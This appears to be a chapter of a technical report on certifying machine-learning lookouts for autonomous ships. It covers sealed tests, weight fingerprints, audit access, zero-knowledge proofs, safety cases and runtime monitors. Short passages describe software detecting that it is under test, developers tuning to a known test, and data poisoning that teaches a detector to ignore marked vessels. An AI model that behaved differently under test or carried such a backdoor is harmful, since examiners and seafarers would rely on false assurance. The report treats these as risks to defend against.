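A sealed test gives little assurance if the developer can install a different network afterwards. A cryptographic fingerprint guards against this. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even one weight in ten million produces a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint or to work back from the fingerprint to the weights, so the developer can register the fingerprint without revealing the weights.

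The test could run like this:

1. The developer and the examiner agree in writing on the ODD, the required distance, the number of encounters, the misses allowed and the number of attempts.
2. The developer freezes everything that affects the output, including the weights, the code, the resizing of pictures, the confidence threshold and the tracker settings, and registers the fingerprint of the whole package.
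3. The developer delivers the package on the model of computer that will go on board, with its storage encrypted. A security chip measures the software as it starts and signs the result, and the examiner compares that with the register.
4. The examiner disconnects the computer from every network and plays the recordings into the sockets that the camera, radar and motion sensors will use, at their real speed.
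5. The examiner compares the reports with the ground truth and tells the developer whether the system passed.
6. A surveyor checks the fingerprint when the ship's crew starts using the system and at later surveys. The computer also logs it at every start, so that an accident investigator can tell which version was running.

The check uses a signature from the chip because a program written by the developer could display the registered fingerprint no matter what software was running. This requires trusting the chip's maker, but the maker has no stake in the test result.

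Playing recordings at real speed, with matching motion data, makes it harder for the software to detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions only during them. The frozen package must contain the compressed version of the network that runs on the onboard computer, because compression can change what the network detects. The fingerprint does not cover the lens, the camera's height or salt on the glass, so the surveyor must check those by eye.

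A developer may offer to run the test on its own servers instead. The weights stay with the developer, but the recordings leave the examiner's control and are no longer sealed after one run. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which concerns general-purpose AI models, notes that limits on how often outsiders may query a model can prevent statistically significant results. A cap on the number of pictures would have the same effect here.

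After a failure, the developer should find out which boats the network missed, for safety's sake. The examiner can hand over those recordings and replace them in the test with new encounters.

### Why the number of attempts needs a limit

If an inadequate network has a 5% chance of passing each fresh test by luck, its chance of failing ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It therefore has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

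| Attempts | Chance that the inadequate network passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who submits ten slightly different versions, none of them good enough, or who takes one version to ten classification societies. The societies would need a shared register of attempts, which has to include tests that the developer stops halfway.

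A developer who has improved the network deserves another chance, and the examiner can allow one by making each test stricter than the last. If an inadequate network has a 2.5% chance of passing the first test, a 1.25% chance of passing the second, and half as much for each test after that, its total chance of ever passing is at most 5%. To show a miss rate below 1 in 4,000, the first three tests would need 14,754, 17,526 and 20,298 encounters with no misses, compared with 11,982 for a single test at 5%. Each further test needs about 2,800 more encounters than the one before.

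Limiting the number of attempts also makes good networks more likely to fail. In the earlier calculation, a network that misses half as often as allowed had a 22% chance of passing the 11,982-encounter test. Three attempts would raise this to 53%, but would also give a barely inadequate network a 14% chance of passing and could require about 36,000 encounters. The 42,000-encounter test, which allows five misses, passes the good network 57% of the time and the inadequate one 5% of the time. If enough recordings exist, the longer test is a better use of them than repeated attempts at the shorter one.

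### Scores and uncertainties

The sealed test normally shows only what reaches the display. If the developer also releases the confidence scores, including those below the threshold, the examiner can distinguish a boat that scored 0.45 for four minutes from one that never scored above 0.02. Changing the threshold or the tracker might get the first boat onto the display, but only better training or another sensor will help with the second.

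Scores also allow a check on the network's confidence. If it gives 500 reports a score near 0.8, about 400 should be real boats. If only 300 are, a tracker that relies on the scores will give too much weight to false reports such as wave crests. Distance estimates can be checked the same way. If the system gives intervals that should contain the true distance 95% of the time, but GPS loggers on 200 boats show that only 140 (70%) do, the closest points of approach it calculates will look more certain than they are.

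A competitor who collected enough scores could use them to train an imitation of the network. The examiner can reduce that risk by keeping the scores on the test computer and leaving with only the analysis.

### Auditing secret training data

The developer can let an examiner look through the training data on its premises without giving him a copy, but the examiner should choose what to look at. To check the labels, he draws 299 encounters at random and looks at one randomly chosen picture from each. If every label is right, he can be 95% confident that a picture drawn this way has less than a 1% chance of being mislabelled. This check takes a few hours. To check coverage, he can ask, for example, for every picture of a wooden boat at dusk and count the different boats and voyages.

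The examiner can also look for vessels that appear in both the training data and the sealed test. If the developer supplies fingerprints of the vessels' MMSI numbers instead of the numbers themselves, anyone with the list can still recover the numbers, because an MMSI has nine digits and an ordinary computer can calculate the fingerprints of all billion possibilities in minutes. It is simpler for the examiner to bring the test list on his own computer, compare the two lists in the room and take away only the result.

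Inspecting the training data cannot show how the network behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce many networks that differ in accuracy and robustness, depending on the design and the training method. Good data can therefore still produce a bad detector. The examiner must also trust the developer's claim that the network was trained on the data provided.

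He can learn from the data where to test. If the data contain three wooden boats at dusk, all from one harbour, he should add wooden boats from other harbours to the sealed set.

### Weights in a secure room

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who see only inputs and outputs miss too much. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the result depends on which ones they think of. Ordinary test sets miss unusual failures. A developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors who find a failure learn little about its cause.

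An examiner who has the network's weights can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each value in an image would affect the score for a boat, in a single backward pass. Without the weights, the examiner could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time and recording the score. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6.2 million values, so this would take 69 hours per image at 25 images a second. Other methods need far fewer trials, but Casper and colleagues consider many of them inefficient substitutes for the gradient.

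An examiner could use the gradient of a ship's detector to search for the hull colour or the amount of haze at which it stops detecting a boat. The examiner could also repeat the test in which researchers weakened the wake inside a network's representation of the picture. This second test requires access to the network's internals.

Only part of the case for inside access applies to ships. Casper and colleagues want auditors to retrain language models slightly to bring out harmful knowledge that developers have suppressed, but a boat detector has no such knowledge. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse large networks thoroughly from the inside. Finding ten pictures that make the network fail also doesn't show how often it misses boats.

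Cen and Alur disagree, though less than the titles of the two papers suggest. They argue that an auditor must at least be able to query the system, and that this level of access is often the best balance because it tests the system people will use, works the same way for every design and costs less. They compare it to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights can also inspect every part. They accept that querying doesn't reveal the developer's intentions or working methods, and that some audits need more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that access to model internals will matter more as auditors exhaust what they can learn from outside.

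When a network serves as a lookout, the sealed test has to come first because no other level of access yields a miss rate. Access to the network's internals is worth the extra effort when nobody will be on the bridge to notice the kinds of boats that the test set left out.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to prevent leaks. The developer can host the examiners on its own premises, much as nuclear plants host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Alternatively, the examiners can write their tests against a mock network and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones. Contracts can add confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest. Some intermediate results, such as the products of weights and activations, may let someone reconstruct the weights, so the parties need a way to settle objections to particular requests.

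### Repeating the training

With the data, the code and the training settings, an examiner can train the network again. The copy will not have the same weights, because training starts from random numbers and graphics cards add numbers in varying order, so the examiner compares the two networks' test results instead. If the original missed 10 of 3,000 encounters and the copy missed 14, chance can easily explain the difference. If the copy missed 90, the developer probably left something out, perhaps extra training data or images that resemble the test images.

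Detectors for ships are small enough that repeating their training is practical. One with some ten million weights trains in days on a few graphics cards, while the largest language models take months on many thousands. The main obstacle is that the developer has to expose everything at once. As a compromise, the developer can repeat the training on its own machines while the examiner watches, chooses the random starting number and takes the fingerprint of the result. If the developer then installs that copy on the ship, the examiner also knows where the weights came from, which can't be established with any other level of access.

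### Proving which network ran without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) explain in *zkComposer* that such proofs are useful for neural networks because a customer who cannot see the weights would not notice if the company swapped the approved network for a cheaper one. With a proof, the company first commits to one set of weights, using something like a fingerprint of them. It then proves that those weights produced each output from the given input. The customer must know the network's design, but not its weights.

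The core of their method is a procedure called sumcheck. Suppose one step of a network adds up the products 0, 2, 3 and 6, and the developer claims that the total is 11. The formula

*h*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*

gives these four products when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The developer commits to *h*, which fixes it without revealing it, and the two parties go through three rounds:

- The developer adds up *h* over both values of *y* and sends the result, 5*x* + 3. The examiner checks that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. He then picks a random *x*, say 4, where the formula gives 23.
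- The developer sends *h*(4, *y*) = 7*y* + 8. The examiner checks that 8 and 15 add up to 23 and picks a random *y*, say 5, which gives 43.
- The developer opens the commitment at that single point, where *h*(4, 5) = 8 + 15 + 20 = 43, and the examiner accepts.

A developer who falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different straight line in the first round. Two different lines meet at one point at most, and the examiner picks from more than 10⁷⁵ numbers, so he would almost certainly catch the lie. The examiner never adds up the four products himself, which saves much work when there are millions of them. Real systems also mask the numbers with random values so that the examiner learns nothing about the weights.

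Generating the proof takes the developer computing time, which *ZKTorch* (2025) measured for a range of networks, including the object detector RetinaNet, on a server with 64 threads and 4 terabytes of memory. Sanjaya and colleagues split the proof for the image classifier VGG16 into five parts that run in parallel, which cut the time from 67 seconds to 21. The software company Polyhedra advertises a much faster proof for the same classifier, but on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

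| Source | Network and task | Machine | Time to prove one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ZKTorch* | RetinaNet, finds objects in 800 × 800 pixels | 64 threads | 14.7 hours |
| *ZKTorch* | ResNet-50, classifies 224 × 224 pixels | 64 threads | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Sanjaya and colleagues | VGG16, classifies one picture | 192 cores | 21 seconds |
| Polyhedra | VGG-16, classifies 32 × 32 pixels | 1 core | 2.2 seconds |

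The lookout is closest to the first row. The server would take nearly 15 hours to prove one picture, during which a ship at 18 knots would cover 265 nautical miles. Checking that proof takes another 20 minutes, far longer than running the detector. Proving every picture in a sealed test of 12,000 encounters, with 300 pictures each, would take the server about 6,000 years.

Spot checks take less computation. The developer commits to all the outputs, and the examiner then asks for proofs of 299 random ones. If all the proofs are valid, they again give a limit of 1%, this time on the share of outputs that came from another network. Generating the 299 proofs still takes the server six months. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI platform vendors it examined sold such proofs as a product, and concluded that the method still needs research and development.

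These proofs work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the network first. In *ZKTorch*, RetinaNet's mean average precision fell only slightly, from 37.57% to 37.53%. But the proof covers the rounded version, so the ship would have to run that version.

Even if the proof took no time or computing power to produce, it would establish only which network produced the output. It would still be valid if the registered network missed every grey wooden boat. The proof also does not show that the picture came from the ship's camera.

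Some researchers try to prove more than a network's identity. *Certified but Private* (2026) proves that a hidden network's answer stays the same under small changes to the picture. Its smallest networks, which read handwritten digits and have two or three layers of 20 neurons, took 23 to 106 seconds per proof. Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues (2026), in *Hermes' Seal*, consider that proving a car's entire perception network takes too much computation. They instead prove, in 8 milliseconds, that its reports comply with a public rule, such as a minimum confidence. A boat that the network missed does not appear in the reports, so missing it cannot break such a rule. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works on proofs of training, which could one day make it unnecessary to repeat the training. So far it deals with language models, and it estimates the total computation from measurements of single operations.

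A ship rarely needs these proofs, because the examiner can inspect the computer on board and check its fingerprint. They are useful when the network runs on the developer's servers ashore. They are also useful after a collision, when a court wants to know whether the registered network produced a logged output and the developer will not release the weights. The court could wait 15 hours for a proof covering one picture.

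### Components from other companies

The company that sells a perception system may not have the proprietary information an examiner needs. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, note that several organisations often develop an AI system together and iteratively, which traditional safety standards did not anticipate. For example, an examiner who wanted the training data behind Anschütz's new camera recognition would probably have to ask SEA.AI, which supplies the technology.

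| Component | What the seller may not know | What the examiner can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | Which pictures its maker trained it on | Its name, version and fingerprint; a sealed test with unpublished recordings only |
| Labelled pictures | Who labelled them, and from which ships | A random sample to inspect |
| Camera software | How it sharpens and compresses the picture | The version, and notice of every change |
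| Software that fits the network to the onboard chip | How it rounds the weights | The test results of the fitted version |
| Complete detection module | Almost everything | A separate confidentiality agreement with its maker |

The pretrained network causes the most trouble. If its maker trained it on pictures from the internet, those pictures may include the public maritime datasets, and the seller cannot rule this out. Someone may also have planted pictures that teach the network to ignore vessels with a certain marking. A sealed test would reveal this only if it happened to include a vessel with that marking. Casper and colleagues consider such poisoning a particular risk for systems trained on internet data and recommend access to the training data to look for it.

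Shared components also weaken the case for redundancy. Cameras from two vendors may miss the same hull if both vendors started from the same pretrained network. Multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the cameras fail independently, so the examiner should ask for the list of components before accepting that calculation.

After an accident, access is usually worse than before. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a regulator called in after the event as the typical investigator who has only inputs and outputs and depends on the model's owner for anything more. By then the maker of a component may be bankrupt or in a lawsuit. The shipowner can preserve access by having each supplier deposit an encrypted copy of the weights and training records with a notary or classification society, to be released under agreed conditions. The deposit also needs a registered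 fingerprint so that investigators can check that it is the right version.

### Trade secrets, test data and examiners' skills

Developers have good reasons to keep their recordings and network weights secret. The recordings took years to collect at sea, and a competitor with the weights would have the product. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that AI companies in general disclose less as competition grows. Someone with the weights could also calculate a paint pattern that stops the network from detecting a smuggler's boat.

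Secrecy gives a network only limited protection. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that researchers developed on open networks and that then worked on hidden ones. Such attacks would be easier still against a detector built on a public pretrained network. They also argue that auditors under contract need not pose a greater risk than the developer's own staff, who regularly move to competitors. Both points support giving auditors controlled access rather than none. A developer whose camera only advises the crew can reasonably keep the weights to itself, but one who wants the bridge left empty is asking other people at sea to depend on the network. That developer should at least give auditors access to the training data and a secure room in which to examine the network.

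The IEC technical report TR 5469, as Barker and colleagues describe it, separates the uses of AI in a similar way. It has one level for systems in which the AI can make decisions automatically and another for those in which it cannot, and it requires more rigorous evidence at higher levels.

The developer, the classification society, the flag administration or an independent institute could hold the test data. A developer who holds the data can train on them. A classification society has experience and ships to record from, but it usually takes payment from the company whose product it examines, which in Cen and Alur's terms makes it an external auditor and not a third party. A flag administration is more independent, but few could record and label 12,000 encounters on their own. An institute funded by several administrations would be the best keeper, provided it adds new recordings every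 year to replace those revealed when a network fails a test.

The administration also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of a presumption, and the choice of presumption can decide the outcome. Suppose the limit is 1 miss in 4,000 encounters and the examiner tests 1,000. If the examiner presumes that the network is adequate and rejects it only on strong evidence, at the 5% level, the network fails only if it misses at least two. A network that misses 1 in 1,000, four times the limit, would then pass 74% of the time. If the examiner presumes that the network is inadequate, even zero misses in 1,000 encounters is not enough for it to pass. The second presumption is fairer for a secret network, because the developer is the one who can produce more evidence.

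The most practical objection to deeper access is the skill it requires. Koch and colleagues designed their procedure so that the examiner need not understand the network, and recommend an automated test facility that feeds in the data and calculates the results. An administration with an ordinary technical staff could run such a facility. Gradient searches and inspections of training data require people who have built such networks, most of whom work for the developers. A small flag administration with two autonomous ships on its register could not keep one such person busy, but it could pay for a few weeks a year at a shared laboratory.

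## Building the safety case and keeping it valid in service

When a ship is submitted for approval, its owner may have a detection-range calculation, a coverage table, a sealed-test result and a sea-trial report. The owner must still explain, in a document called the safety case, how these together show that the ship is safe to sail. Hawkins and colleagues adopt a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

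Shipping has little tradition of writing safety cases. Haugen, writing from inside DNV GL (now DNV), explained in *The Importance of Assuring Algorithm-based Verification Agents* (2019) that classification societies do not use them explicitly. Their certification has only an implied top claim, that the system is safe and complies with class rules. An assessor may therefore find that nobody has written down how a test score supports the decision to rely on a network.

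### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York wrote AMLAS for the part of the safety case that covers a learned component. AMLAS has six stages, and the developer ends each one by filling in a template argument with claims and evidence.

1. Scoping: safety engineers decide what the ship needs from the network, allowing for other safeguards such as radar or an officer.
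2. Requirements: they turn that need into figures that someone can test, for ordinary performance and for robustness to changes such as fading light.
3. Data: the developer collects and checks separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: the developer trains candidate networks, picks one using the internal test set and logs the reasons.
5. Verification: people independent of the developers test that network against every requirement, on data the developers have never seen.
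6. Deployment: engineers install the network, test it within the whole system and plan for the times when it is wrong.

The stages repeat. If verification turns up boats lost in sun glare, the developer goes back to collecting data, or even to the requirement.

Barker and colleagues consider AMLAS a structured approach that is still evolving and does not yet suit the highest safety integrity levels. Functional-safety standards use these levels to set how much evidence a safety function needs. An automated lookout on an unattended bridge would probably fall in the highest levels, so its developer would need evidence beyond what AMLAS's six stages produce.

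### A safety case for the six-metre boat

Take the 18-knot ship from the detection-range example, with an officer on watch. Her top claim might be that by day, in visibility over five miles and winds up to Beaufort 3, missed detections cause no more than one collision with a small craft in 2,000 ship-years. The argument beneath it could look like this:

| Stage | Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
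|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | A miss rate of 1 in 4,000 encounters keeps collisions within the limit | Risk calculation | The officer and the boat each fail one time in ten |
| Requirements | A report at three miles leaves time to turn | Turn calculation, simulator runs | The boat is stopped |
| Data | The recordings cover the boats on this route | Coverage table, data log | The planner asked at every harbour |
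| Learning | The chosen threshold meets the range and the false-alarm limit together | Development log, internal tests | The internal test set shares no voyages with training |
| Verification | The system misses fewer than 1 in 4,000 | 11,982 sealed encounters without a miss | The list of boats present is complete |
| Deployment | The system works on board as it did in the test, and warns the crew when it does not | Hardware tests, sea trial, monitors | Officers act on alerts |

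The first row contains the weakest part of the argument. The earlier risk calculation showed that collisions rise in proportion to the share of the network's missed boats that the officer also overlooks, whatever the other rows contain. AMLAS takes the requirement allocated to the network as an input and records the assumption that it is correct. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to allow for human fallback and automation bias when they set the requirement, but that work belongs to the safety case for the whole ship. A developer can therefore complete all six stages correctly and still have an argument that depends on a guess about how often the officer will overlook boats the network misses.

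A better sealed test would not fix this. Burton argues that a measured failure rate will typically not be enough by itself. The assessor also needs evidence about what causes the network's errors and how well other measures stop those errors from becoming accidents. The linking argument for cars by Salay and colleagues also depends on a believable figure at each link.

### Confirmation bias, and confidence as a number

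People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on building such cases, considers confirmation bias a natural concern because the writers tend to interpret new evidence as support. Outside reviews are a good defence, but they are typically late and infrequent. The manifesto recommends recording defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false, and the answer to each, much as engineers keep a hazard log. It also recommends a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses both in a similar way.

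For the six-metre boat, the countercase would start from the claim that this ship will run down a small craft within a few years, and its writer would look for the easiest way to support that claim. For example, the recordings might contain none of the grey open boats from a harbour that nobody visited. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), written about general-purpose AI, suggests appointing challengers whose explicit job is to find such flaws. This works only if the challengers can demand evidence and lose nothing when the ship fails its assessment.

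The other common criticism is that nobody can quantify how convincing an argument is. The same 2025 study attempted this for a seven-component fragment of a safety case. Reaching 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. One method adds the seven 0.7% doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, while the other multiplies the seven probabilities. Both give about 95%.

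The same exercise for the boat uses invented confidences of 98% in the requirement, 90% in the data, 95% in the sealed test, 70% in the officer and 95% in deployment. The doubts add up to 52%, which leaves 48% confidence in the top claim, while multiplying the confidences gives 56%. Raising confidence in the sealed test to 99% would add four points to the 48%, and raising confidence in the officer to 90% would add 20.

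These numbers are judgements, and treating a statistical confidence level as a probability is a simplification. They are of little use for judging whether the ship is safe, but the owner can use them to decide what to work on over the next month. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) lists missing guidance, poor safety culture and uncertainty about how far to trust the confidence assessment itself among the barriers practitioners face.

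### Will the officer catch what the network misses?

Strengthening the officer's row requires testing officers. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) tested 60 seafarers on a simulated bridge, half of them qualified officers and half cadets with at least a year at sea. They had paperwork to do, and routine alarms sounded every five minutes. After twelve and a half minutes the gyrocompass began to drift, and the autopilot followed it off course by one degree a minute. A further alarm sounded twelve and a half minutes after the drift began.

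Eighteen of the 60 noticed the fault, nine of them before the last alarm, and only three diagnosed it correctly. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, 12 of 28 seafarers noticed the fault (Chan, Norman and colleagues, 2022, *Autonomous maritime operations and the influence of situational awareness within maritime navigation*).

Officers may be more likely to notice a missed boat than a drifting compass, because the heading display looked normal throughout, whereas an officer who looks out of the window has some chance of seeing a hull. But the experiment may also have overstated officers' vigilance, since the participants knew they were being tested and kept watch for half an hour instead of four hours. If officers overlooked 70% of the boats that the network missed, the tolerable miss rate would fall from 1 in 4,000 encounters to 1 in 28,000.

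Training made a large difference. Half of the 60 participants watched a five-minute video on situational awareness, automation bias and complacency, and 50% of them noticed the fault. The other half watched one on autopilots, electronic charts and radar, and 10% of them noticed it. Because everyone watched a video just before the exercise, the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or how untrained officers would have done.

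In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket after her GPS lost its signal and her officers failed to notice that she was about 17 miles off course. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) contrasts the investigators' criticism of those officers with research showing that people monitor automation poorly, rely on warnings instead of manual checks, and trust a system that has been reliable. By this account, a reliable detector makes the officers who back it up less likely to catch its errors.

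Frequent alarms also wear down attention. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm-related events on 11 vessels and found that most alarms had little operational value. According to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*, fewer than half of the ships stayed under the recommended 30 alarms an hour, and crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or bypassed the circuits. Much of this concerns engine rooms, but Marine Link gives a peak of 74 alarms an hour on the bridge, from an earlier Lloyd's Register study. Crews there can still miss alerts from a camera system that keeps to one false alert a watch, so the false-alarm limit should take account of the other alarms on the bridge.

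Officers can also reject good advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people in simulated ship encounters did better when they followed a decision aid, but they followed it less when it advised a turn that went against the procedure they had learned. Explaining that the aid took the procedure into account raised compliance. Officers may also reject an alert for a six-metre boat at three miles, because they cannot see the boat without binoculars and may think the camera is wrong.

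In his November 2026 op-ed *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, Tsipursky proposes an exercise for this. The instructor shows a reassuring summary from the system, then supplies a conflicting observation, and the trainee has to explain the discrepancy. He offers no results, but an instructor could get them in a simulator by hiding one boat from the system's display during an otherwise quiet watch and recording whether the officer finds it. If 29 officers in a row found it, the assessor could claim with 95% confidence that officers overlook fewer than one in ten, at least in the simulator. This test is much smaller than the 11,982 encounters for the network, and it addresses the weakest row in the table.

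### Crew and network in the same fog

Suppose the network misses 1 boat in 100 and the officer misses 1 in 10. Multiplying gives 1 in 1,000, but only if the boats that the network misses are no harder for the officer than the rest. Fog breaks that condition. In the following invented example, both averages are exactly as stated:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Network misses | Officer misses | Both miss, as a share of all encounters |
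|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 0.53% | 7.4% | 0.04% |
| Fog | 5% | 10% | 60% | 0.30% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.34% |

About 1 boat in 300 is missed by both the network and the officer, more than three times the rate found by multiplying their overall miss rates, and nine-tenths of those shared misses happen in fog. Even this figure is too low, because the example still multiplies the two rates within each row, and within fog the faintest hulls are the hardest for both to detect. If the officer overlooked every boat that the network missed, the combined rate would be 1 in 100, the same as the network's alone.

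The correct calculation multiplies the network's miss rate by the share of the boats it misses that the officer also misses. That share is 34% in the table and was 40% in the earlier silent-trial example. Until someone measures it for the ship in question, the safety case should give the officer little credit in fog.

The two sometimes fail differently, which is the best argument for having both. Orca AI's *Lloyd's Register live trial confirms AI detection gains at sea* reports that the officer on the voyage from Gioia Tauro first learned of an unlit wooden boat, adrift at night, from the thermal camera. It also reports that, across 739 relevant targets in the trial, the system had 94% precision and missed 1.4%, or about ten.

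Those figures are not enough to determine how often both fail. The assessors took observations every five minutes in crowded water, so they could have counted the same vessel several times. They also built the list of targets from radar, AIS and what people on the bridge could see, with the officer's help, so it leaves out any boat that nobody noticed.

A safety case that relies on the officer needs both the silent trial described earlier and the hidden-boat test. The silent trial can measure how often the network and the officer both fail in fog, but not how much less an officer looks out once he trusts the screen. The hidden-boat test measures that change, but in simulated fog.

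### Monitors for uncertainty, unfamiliar images and radar disagreement

If the officer may be looking elsewhere, the system has to detect when its output is doubtful. Jungbauer, of the naval electronics company TKMS Atlas Elektronik, separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from sensor noise, such as grain in a thermal image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and it should rise when the scene is unlike anything in the training data.

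A common way to estimate the second kind of uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starts and compare their outputs. If five networks score a smudge at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their disagreement is a warning. But if they all learned from the same data and it contained no grey wooden boats, all five may score such a boat at 0.02, and their agreement would give no warning that they had missed it.

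Other monitors compare the whole picture with the training pictures. The 2018 paper that introduced one such method, ODIN, reports a test on small photographs from a collection the network had not trained on. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, a simple baseline let through 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, and ODIN let through 4.3%.

Those are good results, but they would still produce too many false alarms on a ship. Rejecting 5% of familiar pictures at one picture a second means 180 false alarms an hour before any filtering. Suppose filtering reduces this to 5% of ordinary encounters, 1 in 100 encounters is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95% of those. In 10,000 encounters it would flag 95 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The task is also harder at sea because a distant boat can be very small in the picture. A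 boat six pixels wide and three high covers 18 pixels out of two million, which will barely affect a monitor that assesses the whole picture. Such monitors are suited to detecting fog, glare and a dirty lens.

Measured rates for ships are hard to find, and Jungbauer's abstract gives none. In *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025), the proposed method beat two others in most scenarios, although the results varied with the vessel and the amount of noise. It predicts whether the ship's state, not the camera image, will leave the normal range, and its developers have not yet tested it on operational data from real vessels.

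A cross-check against radar avoids part of the problem, because radar does not share the camera's training data. If radar holds a steady track two miles ahead and the camera detects nothing, the system can alert the officer. The cross-check's detection rate is the share of the camera's missed boats that radar tracks, which was between 40% and 80% in the earlier example. False alarms come from waves that radar tracks as boats, so they are more common in rough weather.

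Radar can also reveal slow deterioration in the network. With a tolerable miss rate of 1 in 4,000 and 200 critical encounters a year, it would take years for a worsening network to produce enough misses to notice. Deterioration shows up much sooner in the distance at which the camera first reports boats that radar has already found. If that distance varies from boat to boat with a standard deviation of 0.8 miles, the average over 50 boats is accurate to about 0.1 miles, so a drop from 3.4 to 3.0 miles is easy to detect.

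Haugen warns that if a system's developer also builds the algorithm that monitors it, the same biases can affect both and hide critical defects. An assessor can reduce this risk by requiring another team to set the monitor's thresholds using its own recordings.

### What the ship does when a monitor fires

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to predict the network's errors, log them, and show that the system responds acceptably to each one. Jungbauer suggests that the route planner widen its safety margins as uncertainty rises, or put the ship into a minimum risk condition, which is a state chosen in advance as the safest available.

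In *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (2022), Murray, Rødseth and colleagues from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the sensor maker Kongsberg Seatex favour handing control to a person, usually at a shore centre. They do not expect that person to stay alert through hours of automatic sailing, so the system has to call them in time to take over. They think fixed rules are probably the best way to decide when to call.

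A ship may not be able to slow down fast enough when visibility drops. Suppose haze cuts the camera's range for a six-metre boat to 1.5 miles. By the earlier turn calculation, the ship would have to slow from 18 knots to 7.5 to pass half a mile clear. A loaded container ship may need ten minutes or more to lose that much speed, and until then she is going too fast to pass that far from a boat the camera has just detected. The monitor therefore has to trigger while visibility is still falling, or an officer has to be on the bridge already.

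A false alarm that slows the ship wastes fuel and may make it miss its berth, and a crew that faces several a day will look for a way to switch the monitor off. The safety case should record how often these alarms occur. If the monitor fires for a tenth of the voyage, the system covers only nine-tenths, and the owner must show who keeps the lookout during the remaining tenth.

### What new weights invalidate

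Sooner or later the developer will want to replace the network, perhaps because crews have reported boats that it missed. Hawkins and colleagues require the deployment stage again for every update. How much of the remaining evidence survives depends on what it was about:

| Evidence | After a change of weights | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and detection-range calculations | Still valid | Nothing, unless speed, route or crewing changes |
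| Data log and coverage table | Incomplete | Add the new data; check for overlap with the sealed test |
| Miss rate from the sealed test | Void | The whole test |
| Encounters counted at sea | Void as a count | Replay the recordings through the new version |
| Timing on the onboard computer | Valid if the network's design and size are the same | A short check |
| Confidence scores and monitor thresholds | Void | Recalibrate both |
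| Tests of officers | Doubtful | Repeat if alerts become more or less frequent |

Retraining voids the sealed test because the network uses the same weights to detect every boat. Training on more pictures of glare adjusts weights that the network also uses for hulls at dusk, so the developer cannot confine the change to the fault. Murray and colleagues list two such problems among the difficulties of managing a learned model: tracing why performance changed after retraining, and keeping a new version compatible with the old.

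A new version can have a better total score and still miss boats that the old version detected. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 3,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 15. If the new version catches 15 of the boats the old one missed, it must also miss 10 that the old one caught, perhaps including one from a harbour the ship passes every week. The improvement may also be luck, because if the two versions were equally good, the 25 changed results would split 15 to 10 or better in the new version's favour about one time in five. The developer should list and explain every boat that the new version lost, as well as check that past failures stay fixed.

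The owner also has to know that a change has happened. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI applications whose suppliers update the model without the system owner's control, so that the approved version no longer exists. A perception system with components from several companies runs the same risk. Haugen notes that a local surveyor can hardly verify a software update, and that calendar-based surveys suit a propeller shaft, which wears, better than they suit software. Checking the fingerprint of the weights against that of the approved version at every start catches an unannounced change. A new fingerprint could then trigger a survey, whatever the date.

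### Learning after certification, and changes approved in advance

In 2022 Murray and colleagues wrote that a safety-certified autonomous vehicle could not realistically keep learning after certification. Approval establishes that a system is good enough when it enters service. Further learning changes the system, and it is hard to prove that the new behaviour brings no new dangers. They did not object on these grounds to a trained network that stays fixed.

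A lookout network that kept learning from its ship's own voyages would need someone to label the data. Without labels, it would learn to treat every boat it missed as empty water, and each further miss would reinforce the error.

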